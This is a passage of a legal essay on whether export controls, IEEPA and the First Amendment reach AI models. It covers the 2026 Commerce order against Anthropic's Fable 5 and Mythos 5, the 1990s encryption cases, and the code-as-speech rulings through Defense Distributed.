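The government would answer that Congress was modernising export law in 2018 and had no reason to free controlled technology from sanctions while doing so. It would ask the court to treat the old section numbers as a reference to ECRA. It could also cite *Jam v. International Finance Corp.*, in which the Supreme Court explained in 2019 that a statute citing another by section number ordinarily adopts the cited text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted. On that view, sections 5 and 6 remain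 part of IEEPA, and a judge would ask whether a current control is of the type they described.

A court would probably prefer one of the government's readings, because the literal one looks like a drafting accident. But "controlled" seems to require an actual control, not just the power to impose one, so the government needs to point to an export rule that covers the model.

For a few months in 2025, the government had an export control on advanced closed weights under the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay says that Commerce did rescind the rule, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to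 Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. The difference could matter in court because, if the entry for weights is still formally on the control list, the government could argue that weights remain controlled even though nobody enforces the control.

All of this matters only if the president wants to use IEEPA itself, for instance to freeze payments connected with an export. If the government only wants to stop the export, it can rely on ECRA.

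### The encryption cases

Export controls and IEEPA were much harder to separate in the 1990s. The 1979 Act was temporary, and whenever it lapsed the president declared an emergency and kept the export regulations in force under IEEPA. One lapse began in August 1994, a few months after Congress had widened the informational materials exception. During that lapse, the ordinary export rules depended on IEEPA, which denied the president power over exports of information, and two people who wanted to publish encryption programs tried to take advantage of this.

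The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued after the State Department classified his encryption program, Snuffle, as a defence article. In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to Commerce. The rules then rested on IEEPA instead of an arms export statute, so Bernstein added a claim that the president had exceeded his IEEPA powers. He argued that IEEPA limits the regulation of information protected by the First Amendment, and that Clinton had not identified an international emergency.

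The government replied that courts cannot review the president's determinations under IEEPA and that the Act allows export controls on encryption anyway. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), the judge took up the statutory claim first, because courts should avoid constitutional questions when they can, but that claim did not settle the case. Bernstein won under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

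Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He alleged that the executive violated the constitutional separation of powers by regulating encryption software under IEEPA. In *Junger v. Daley*, Gwin (1998) granted summary judgment to the government, so Junger's IEEPA claim failed along with his First Amendment claims.

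Officials might also draw on the encryption rules when writing an order about AI. In his order, Clinton stated that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity, rather than because of any informational value". Judge Nichols, who decided the TikTok case in Washington, would have looked to this kind of statement to identify the government's goals. Officials could say the same of model weights, and they would have a better argument than they had with TikTok's videos, because people use weights mainly to run a model.

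But under the encryption rules, anyone could export a printed book containing encryption source code, while exporting the same code on a disk required a licence. That distinction is hard to reconcile with an exception that applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The government's best answer is that the exception's closing sentence excluded encryption altogether, since Commerce had described its encryption controls as serving both national security and foreign policy, the subjects of sections 5 and 6. Bernstein could have replied that those sections had lapsed and therefore controlled nothing. A developer could make much the same argument today because the sections have been repealed.

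### What changed in 2018

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly under ECRA, a permanent statute, so it no longer needs a declared emergency to keep the whole system in force. The informational materials exception limits only the authority that section 1702 of IEEPA grants. ECRA has no equivalent, so when BIS forbids an export under ECRA, a court has no obvious reason to ask whether the item is informational material.

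ECRA is only a partial substitute for IEEPA. It covers exports, further shipments from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and the release of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. It does not cover imports, so the government could not use it to stop Americans from downloading Chinese weights. It also gives BIS no general power to stop an American company from training a model with American staff and chips.

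### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version, with added safeguards, of its more powerful Mythos 5. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

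At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* that the company now needed an individual licence before sharing either model with a foreigner in any country. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not lawful permanent residents. The company had about 90 minutes to comply.

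Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it responded to the export order by switching both models off for everyone, including American customers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

The government was worried about a reported way of getting past Fable's safeguards and using the model for cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

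The administration soon relaxed the order. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, having decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The permission covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). By the next day Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

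In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### The legal grounds for the order

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company, usually in private, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. BIS had often used such letters to stop exports of advanced chips to China.

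One of the two provisions Commerce based the order on, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. Fear of Russian military intelligence might well justify blocking users in Moscow, but it is a much weaker reason to block a programmer in Toronto, particularly as the letter, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, did not explain which military intelligence uses the models enabled.

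Most of the order therefore depended on the other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of ECRA, which authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section isn't limited to particular countries, but it also provides for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify such technologies. A challenger could argue that Commerce may impose interim controls only on technologies that the agencies have already identified. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). No court has ruled on whether the law requires that review.

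Commerce must also show that it was controlling "technology". Under ECRA, the word covers information "necessary" for some other item, while the EAR use "required" instead. Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter named no item for which Fable or Mythos was required. The EAR's definition lists "models" as a form that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters cannot have been thinking of AI models.

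### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic never sent Fable's weights to its customers. Commerce therefore had to treat access to the running model as an export, and in its letter it targeted both sending the models abroad and the "release of the model" to foreigners. The restriction on release comes from the deemed export rule in section 734.13 of the EAR, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

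Export controls fit the case of an Anthropic engineer from Brazil who works directly with model weights, but a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. He also thinks such a control could be counterproductive, since it might exclude the researchers needed to fix the safety problem.

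BIS's past statements favour the view that these users receive no export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. When BIS revised its definition of "release" in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that having potential access to technology is not one. The person does not necessarily learn how the technology works in either case.

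Commerce could answer that AI models differ from other cloud software because foreign laboratories can distill them, as Anthropic itself has warned. Access to a model's answers would then amount, in the long run, to access to the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run but people can barely understand. The deemed export rule covers the release of source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. The essay argues that a chatbot's answer likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. The analogy is persuasive on the wording of the rule, and arguably favours Anthropic more than the essay suggests, since distillation produces a different model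 rather than recovering the original's weights. Commerce's practical concern is stronger, because a rival may care more about copying a model's abilities than about obtaining the file.

The government has a better argument about some individual answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something that the EAR control, such as software for cyberattacks. The provider plainly releases the answer to the user, so the dispute about the word "release" would not arise. But most answers contain no such information. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

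Commerce also didn't write the letter that way. It imposed the requirement on the models themselves and didn't mention categories of output. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that access to answers that don't exist yet is only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Under OFAC's fully-created rule, the government benefits from saying that a model's future answers don't exist yet, because the informational materials exception then doesn't protect them. But the same fact makes it harder to say under the EAR that the provider has exported anything.

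Commerce has a good case for controlling the weights and some dangerous answers. Its case for treating all use of a hosted model as an export is much weaker, mainly because BIS told companies the opposite for years.

### The exemption for published software

The EAR also protect public information, since section 734.7 generally excludes published technology and software from the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this exclusion to the informational materials exception, because both reflect First Amendment values, and presents it as a plausible defence for Anthropic.

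A defence under section 734.7 would be difficult for a hosted model, because hundreds of millions of people may be able to use the model without anyone outside the company having a copy of the software. Anthropic had made Fable's service available to the public but kept the weights secret. A developer that lets anyone download its weights has a much stronger claim, which doesn't depend on whether weights resemble films or news feeds.

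BIS can change the exemption, however, because it comes from a regulation. In 1996, BIS stopped applying the EAR's exemption for publicly available software to encryption software, and Clinton declared that exports could be harmful even if foreigners could get comparable products elsewhere. Under the new rules, making encryption software available for download from abroad was an export unless the person posting it took precautions to keep foreigners out. Gwin found that these precautions were so difficult to take that almost any posting on the internet was an export. BIS could write a similar rule for model weights. The developer could then no longer rely on section 734.7 and would have to turn to the First Amendment.

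Timing may matter even under the current text. If BIS sent a letter the day before a planned release, the weights would still be unpublished. The developer would argue that section 734.7 allows posting them for everyone, while BIS would argue that the developer needed a licence before the first foreign download.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic negotiated and did not sue over the order. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June 2026. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management software for lawyers. It had built its platform around Fable 5 and employed Canadian programmers who worked from Canada. It asked the court to set aside the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. The Next Web reported that Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

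Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion argued in paragraphs 80 to 84 of the complaint that Fable and its outputs are informational materials, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

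The problem with that argument is that the exception limits IEEPA, but Commerce had cited ECRA. A challenger could try to connect the two statutes in several ways, but none is very convincing.

The government might still defend the order under IEEPA. BIS still lists IEEPA among the statutes supporting part 744 of the EAR, which includes section 744.22, and some of the controls in that part do carry out IEEPA sanctions. If government lawyers used IEEPA to fill a gap in their authority, the exception would apply to that portion of the order. So it made sense for Legion to raise the exception in advance, even if the exception could not defeat the order by itself. But if ECRA is sufficient on its own, also citing IEEPA does not make the order subject to IEEPA's limits.

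Legion could also have argued that the court should interpret ECRA in light of IEEPA, because Congress would not have protected exports of information in one statute and let officials block them under another. This argument is hard to make because the exception's closing sentence lets national security export controls prevail over the protection for information, even within IEEPA. Congress is unlikely to have wanted the same protection to limit the export control statute.

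A more modest version of the argument is more promising. Commerce might defend its order by pointing out that OFAC already treats cloud software as a service it can restrict. Legion could answer that OFAC's power over cloud services is subject to the informational materials exception, and that Commerce should not claim a similar power without that limit. This would give a judge a reason not to expand the meaning of "export" by analogy to IEEPA, though it wouldn't prove that Fable is informational material.

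Legion also had a procedural problem because Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A challenger can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers or violated the Constitution, but that is much harder than showing that they explained a decision badly. Legion's claim that hosted access is not an export suits this narrower review better than a complaint about the 90-minute deadline would.

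No judge decided any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at the firm, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion might have been able to continue the case by pointing to Lutnick's statement that Commerce could reimpose the controls. But with the models working again, it had little immediate reason to pay for the litigation.

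### Why the government might still need IEEPA

If a court held that using a hosted model is not an export, the president might turn back to IEEPA. IEEPA is broader than ECRA in some respects, because it covers dealings in any property in which a foreigner has an interest, and OFAC already uses it against cloud services in Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions a possible basis for an IEEPA order, the 2019 emergency over communications technology, which the first Trump administration used against TikTok.

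The essay argues that this route is even weaker than export controls. Trump declared the 2019 emergency mainly to deal with foreign technology coming into the United States. The order also requires officials to identify foreign adversaries, and Canada and Britain hardly fit that description. OFAC has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, and a developer could invoke the informational materials exception again.

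The president therefore has two imperfect tools for stopping foreigners from using a hosted model. Using ECRA avoids the exception but requires him to show that there is an export, while IEEPA lets him restrict services more easily but is subject to the exception. He could try to combine them by having BIS control the weights under ECRA and then using IEEPA to block related payments, arguing that the exception's closing sentence no longer protects the weights. That argument would have to address the sentence's references to repealed sections. Even if it worked, it would cover only the weights, and the developer could still claim that the model's answers are separate exports of information.

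### What Congress can change

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would address hosted access. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mayer Brown still described the bill as pending at the end of June.

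Opponents of the Fable order argue that the House would not have passed the bill if BIS already had the power it grants. The argument has some force, but courts give limited weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, because legislators also vote for bills to remove doubt about existing law. If the bill became law, it would largely settle whether hosted access is a release. BIS would still have to show that the model is an item subject to the EAR, and a developer could still rely on the exemption for published software unless BIS changed it. The informational materials exception wouldn't help the developer, because BIS would be acting under ECRA.

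In March 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring America's Technological Adversaries (DATA) Act, which would have removed sensitive personal data from the exception's protection. Its sponsors were responding to the TikTok rulings. The same month, a group of senators introduced the RESTRICT Act, which would have left the exception alone and given Commerce a separate power to review and prohibit technology deals involving foreign adversaries. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The DATA Act would not have settled whether the exception covers model weights, which raise different problems from personal data, but Congress could remove weights from the exception with a similar provision.

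In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which forbids companies to distribute, update or host TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gives up control of it. App stores and hosting companies that violate the Act risk penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. The 2020 IEEPA order contained very similar prohibitions, but TikTok couldn't invoke the informational materials exception against the Act because the government was not relying on IEEPA. TikTok had to argue instead that the Act was unconstitutional, and it lost in the Supreme Court in January 2025.

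The statute is still in force. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it, and in January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a new joint venture in which ByteDance kept a minority stake. The president can designate other apps that a foreign adversary controls, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and let people share content with one another. An ordinary chatbot that answers each user privately would probably not qualify. The statute does not apply to American developers such as Anthropic, so Congress would have to pass another law to halt their work.

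## When does the First Amendment treat computer code as speech?

An AI developer facing an export control or a new act of Congress could not rely on IEEPA's exceptions. Its main remaining defence would be the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". The developer would first have to show that the files it wants to publish or run count as speech. For software, lawyers usually start with three appeals court rulings from 1999 to 2001, two about encryption programs and one about a program for copying DVDs. Judge Krause (2026) reviewed all three for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* and concluded that the common summary of them, "code is speech", is wrong for some code.

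### Coverage, protection and two kinds of code

The First Amendment covers an activity if free speech principles require the government to justify restricting it. It protects the activity if that justification fails. For example, the First Amendment covers music, so a city that limits the volume of a concert has to defend the limit, but can still win if its reasons are good enough. The First Amendment does not cover burglary, even if the burglar claims to be making a political point.

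Judges often write "protected" both when the First Amendment applies to something and when it bars the government from restricting it, which has caused much of the confusion about code. A ruling that the First Amendment "protects" a program may mean only that the government has to give a court good reasons for restricting it.

Courts also distinguish between source code, which programmers write and can read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a program called a compiler produces from source code for a computer to run. The Second Circuit explained in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001) that the difference in readability is a matter of degree. Experienced programmers can read some object code, and some programming languages are much easier to read than others.

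### *Bernstein* and the cryptographers

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted his encryption program Snuffle to the State Department in June 1992, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He won his First Amendment claim in the trial court, and the government appealed.

In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher, in *Daniel J. Bernstein*, treated the export rules as a licensing scheme that authors had to go through before they could publish. That mattered only if encryption source code was expression, and the panel concluded that it was, based on evidence about how cryptographers work. They used source code to state hypotheses precisely, test them and let colleagues check their results, and it was their "preferred means" of expressing ideas about cryptography.

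The panel did not say that every use of source code is expressive. It gave no opinion on object code, because the record contained no evidence that anyone used it to express ideas. Judge Bright, who voted with the majority, added that source code controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect this function. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages, even if academics sometimes show it to one another.

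The panel decided that a court could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products, as the Department of Justice complained in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). The ruling therefore also benefited other encryption products, even though the panel had not found that they were speech.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999, after a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its export rules, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lawyers can still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

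### *Junger* and the musical score

In June 1997, Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, asked the Commerce Department whether he needed a licence to post his encryption programs online. Officials said he needed one for four of the five programs he had submitted, but they let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code.

The trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that the functional side of source code outweighed its expressive side. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2000. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) wrote that a medium's usefulness should not by itself deprive it of First Amendment protection. He noted that the Supreme Court had applied the First Amendment to burning draft cards, which is a physical act as well as a message. The government also conceded that programmers and scholars can use source code to convey ideas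 about cryptography.

Martin compared source code to a musical score. Most people can't read a score, but musicians use scores to communicate with one another, as programmers do with source code. He concluded that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to share ideas about programming.

Martin found the code's capacity to convey ideas enough for the First Amendment to cover it, whereas the *Bernstein* panel had asked how people in a particular field actually used the code. He left the code's function for a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for the restriction.

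Junger did not win the right to post his programs. The court said that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but that the record did not show whether it did here. Because the government had just amended the export rules, the court sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new version. *Junger* is therefore a ruling about whether the First Amendment covers code, although Martin used the word "protected".

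### *Corley* and the three audiences

Unlike the Sixth Circuit, the Second Circuit also decided whether the restriction before it was lawful. In the 1990s, film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two collaborators reverse-engineered a licensed player and wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption. Johansen was apparently trying to make DVDs play on Linux computers, which had no licensed player, but removing the encryption also made DVDs easy to copy.

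Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an article about DeCSS for his website in November 1999. He included the program's source code and object code because, he testified, in journalism you have to "show your evidence". Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids distributing tools for getting around digital locks. The trial judge ordered him to remove DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

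The appeals judges agreed with Corley that DeCSS was speech. They reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven. Instructions qualify as speech if they convey information that a human can understand, whether a person or a computer is supposed to carry them out. The judges also noted that some programs could already translate English descriptions into source code, so computers might increasingly be able to execute ordinary prose.

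The judges still had to explain their own recent decision in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*. The defendants sold software that gave signals to buy and sell currency futures, and they advised customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". The court had held that the First Amendment did not stop the government from making the sellers register. It accepted that the signals might have been speech for a customer who treated them as advice to consider.

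In *Corley*, the judges reconciled the two cases by asking whom a programmer is addressing:

- Commands to a computer are never protected speech.
- Communication with a program's user may be speech, depending on whether the user is meant to think about the message or just obey it.
- Code that one programmer gives another is speech if it conveys information the recipient can understand.

The same file can reach all three audiences. Corley's readers could study DeCSS to learn how it worked, or click on it and copy a film without learning anything.

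Corley lost because of what the program did. He compared code to a blueprint, but the judges answered that a person must understand a blueprint to build from it, while a computer can run a program at the click of a mouse. Congress had restricted DeCSS because it could unlock DVDs, just as it might restrict skeleton keys that happened to have slogans written on them. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient of the two main tests for restrictions on speech, and upheld the order against posting the program or linking to it.

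### Did these cases protect all code?

None of the three courts held that all code is protected. The *Bernstein* panel ruled only on source code as cryptographers used it, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit held that source code in general is protected but did not decide whether the export rules were valid. The Second Circuit extended protection to object code, but only if the code conveys information to people, and it still ruled against the publisher.

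The popular belief that code is speech is more accurate about whether the First Amendment covers code than about how much it protects code. Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected in 2000 that the reasoning in *Junger* would cover every program, because code always conveys information about itself. He argued that a padlock also shows how padlocks work, yet nobody thinks a padlock is speech. The Second Circuit replied in a footnote that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people can read. It conceded that its approach might cover "many, perhaps most, computer programs" but did not consider that a reason to reject the approach.

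### The printable-gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Days after the company released the plans in May 2013, the State Department ordered it to take them down, saying that posting them online exported technical data about weapons. The company sued in 2015.

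The Fifth Circuit refused to let it post the files while the case continued, reasoning that nobody could recall them once they were online. The judges expressly declined to decide whether the files were speech. The federal government settled in 2018. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

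New Jersey then tried to block the files itself. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed. In November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, some of whose members wanted the files, argued that the law violated the First Amendment.

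The company's collection included computer-aided design (CAD) files, which let a user build and alter a digital model of an object, and computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files. According to the complaint, CAM files are ready to put into a printer, but CAD files are not. The collection also included plain text files about assembly methods and federal gun laws.

### The Third Circuit's test for coverage

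The Third Circuit had not decided when the First Amendment covers code until 12 February 2026, when a three-judge panel unanimously agreed with earlier courts that it sometimes does. But the panel held that a court cannot assume coverage, because all code is functional. The person challenging a restriction must show that the particular use of code it burdens expresses or communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is outside the First Amendment.

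Judge Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score. Music is expressive whenever someone writes or plays it, she wrote, while code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She adopted Kerr's objection and two of his examples. Robbing a bank can teach people how to rob one, and kicking someone in the shins conveys the idea of kicking, but neither act is speech. She also thought that if all code were automatically protected, legislators might be unable to ban the distribution of ransomware, and people injured by products running on defective software might be unable to sue.

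Those last two worries are weaker than they seem. Even if the First Amendment covered ransomware, a ban on it would probably survive, as the order against DeCSS did. The bank robbery example is a poor match for publishing code, because someone who posts a program has not yet done what the program does. The example works better for code that nobody is expected to read, such as the object code inside a washing machine. If the First Amendment covered that code, judges would have to apply free speech tests to ordinary product safety rules.

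To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, the Third Circuit told judges to look at:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

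Suppose a security researcher writes a program that unlocks a brand of car by radio, and publishes the source code in a conference paper so that other researchers can check her method. All five considerations favour coverage. If a company instead sells the program as object code inside a one-button gadget, the First Amendment probably does not cover the sale, because the buyer never sees the code or learns anything from it. The case would be harder if the researcher's source code were on a public website without explanation and most of the people downloading it were car thieves. The judges did not say how much weight each consideration carries, or whether it is enough that a few people read the code for its ideas.

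The three older cases would mostly have the same outcome under this test. Bernstein wrote for other cryptographers, Junger wanted to teach, and Corley used DeCSS as evidence for an article, so each could have described an expressive use to the court. The test matters more for someone who publishes code but cannot identify who reads it or why.

### Is all information speech?

Defense Distributed also argued that its files were speech simply because they were information. It relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". The case was about a state law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers.

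Judge Krause called the sentence dictum, a remark the decision did not depend on. The Supreme Court had assumed for the sake of argument that the records were a mere commodity, and still struck the law down because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. Krause acknowledged in a footnote that the justices had seen "a strong argument" that the records were speech.

The company's other main case was *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which involved a recording of an illegally intercepted phone call. The Supreme Court had treated delivering the recording as pure speech. Judge Krause replied that the call was about a public issue, a teachers' union's bargaining strategy, and that the recording was delivered to tell the recipient what the speakers had said. She took the case to mean that passing on information does not automatically make it speech, and that the purpose of passing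 it on matters.

She thought code was more like a navigational chart. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit had contrasted aeronautical charts, which it called "highly technical tools" and likened to a compass, with a book about wild mushrooms, which it regarded as pure thought and expression. A pilot relies on a chart without questioning it, much as the customers in *Vartuli* were supposed to follow their trading software's instructions.

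The comparison is useful but doesn't settle much, because the mushroom case was about whether a publisher should compensate poisoned readers, not whether the government could ban the book. A court can hold a chart maker liable for a crash without accepting that the government may ban the publication of charts. The Third Circuit's reading of *Sorrell* is also open to challenge, because the Supreme Court stated the principle about information in general terms, even though it didn't need the principle to decide the case.

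### Why the complaint failed

The Third Circuit dismissed the case without deciding whether the gun files are speech, because the complaint contained too little information for the court to apply the test.

The challengers had not explained which of their files the New Jersey law prohibited. A text file about federal gun laws can't program a printer, so the law does not apply to it. The complaint also listed files "concerning" the Liberator without saying what was in them. As far as the judges could tell, some might have been about the pistol's history.

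The complaint was equally vague about expression. It alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The judges considered this a legal conclusion, not a fact, because the complaint did not identify who read the files, how readers used them or what they learned. The complaint did describe the files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, but the judges still could not tell what each type of file conveyed. They noted that CAD and CAM files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code.

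The trial judge had told the challengers what facts he needed and offered them a chance to add those facts. They declined and appealed, so the Third Circuit upheld a dismissal that bars them from bringing the same claim again. Another publisher of gun files could still win with a fuller complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) read the decision as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection if judges find their code expressive enough.

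### The petition to the Supreme Court

The challengers asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the decision. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third Circuit has created a split among the appeals courts. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit treated source code as covered by the First Amendment and considered its function only when weighing the government's reasons. The Third Circuit considers function at the start and may never ask the government for its reasons.

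They say that this order is wrong because the Supreme Court treats threats and incitement as speech despite the harm they cause, and then asks when the government may punish them. They also object that the test forces people with unfamiliar technology to write something like an expert report before a judge will examine the restriction. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the five considerations in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief because the complaint lacked enough facts to apply them. Anyone who needs an urgent injunction would therefore be wise to include evidence of expressive use in the first filing.

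The petition also cites a 2022 case in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that the appeals courts that had addressed the issue agreed that writing and sharing code is protected speech. This case is weaker support because the government had conceded First Amendment coverage.

The disagreement between the courts is narrower than the petition suggests. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the Third Circuit's analysis "differed somewhat" from the earlier rulings. Blackman and Flores describe the disputed category as "communicative computer code", but the Third Circuit said it could not tell whether the gun files communicate anything. *Junger* was about source code, and the complaint did not establish that the gun files are source code. The justices might prefer a case with a fuller record. They would also have to deal with the petition's other question, a long procedural dispute over whether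 the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. On 24 September the justices requested a response, which usually means at least one of them wants to consider the petition more closely, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket for No. 26-184, the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), showed no decision on the petition as of 2 December.

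If the justices decline the case, trial judges in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware must keep using the Third Circuit's test. Those in Ohio will follow *Junger*, and those in New York will follow *Corley*. Judges in California can use reasoning from any of these rulings, but they don't have to follow them or the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*.

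## Are model weights, AI outputs and training speech?

A court could decide that the First Amendment covers only one of the three, because weights, outputs and training differ from each other and from the software in the older code cases. Programmers wrote that software, and other programmers could read it. A training program sets a model's weights, which nobody can read. Anyone can read a model's output, but no person wrote it. Training is an activity, and most of the time it produces nothing that anyone would publish.

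### Instructions for a machine or compressed speech?

The best-known argument against First Amendment coverage for weights comes from Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly tell a computer how to process an input. He printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't say what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software.

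He also considers whether weights might count as scientific data, since the raw output of a seismograph is just as unreadable and weights are in a sense a compressed version of the text a model learned from. He answers that people mostly use weights to run the model, and hardly ever as a description of anything.

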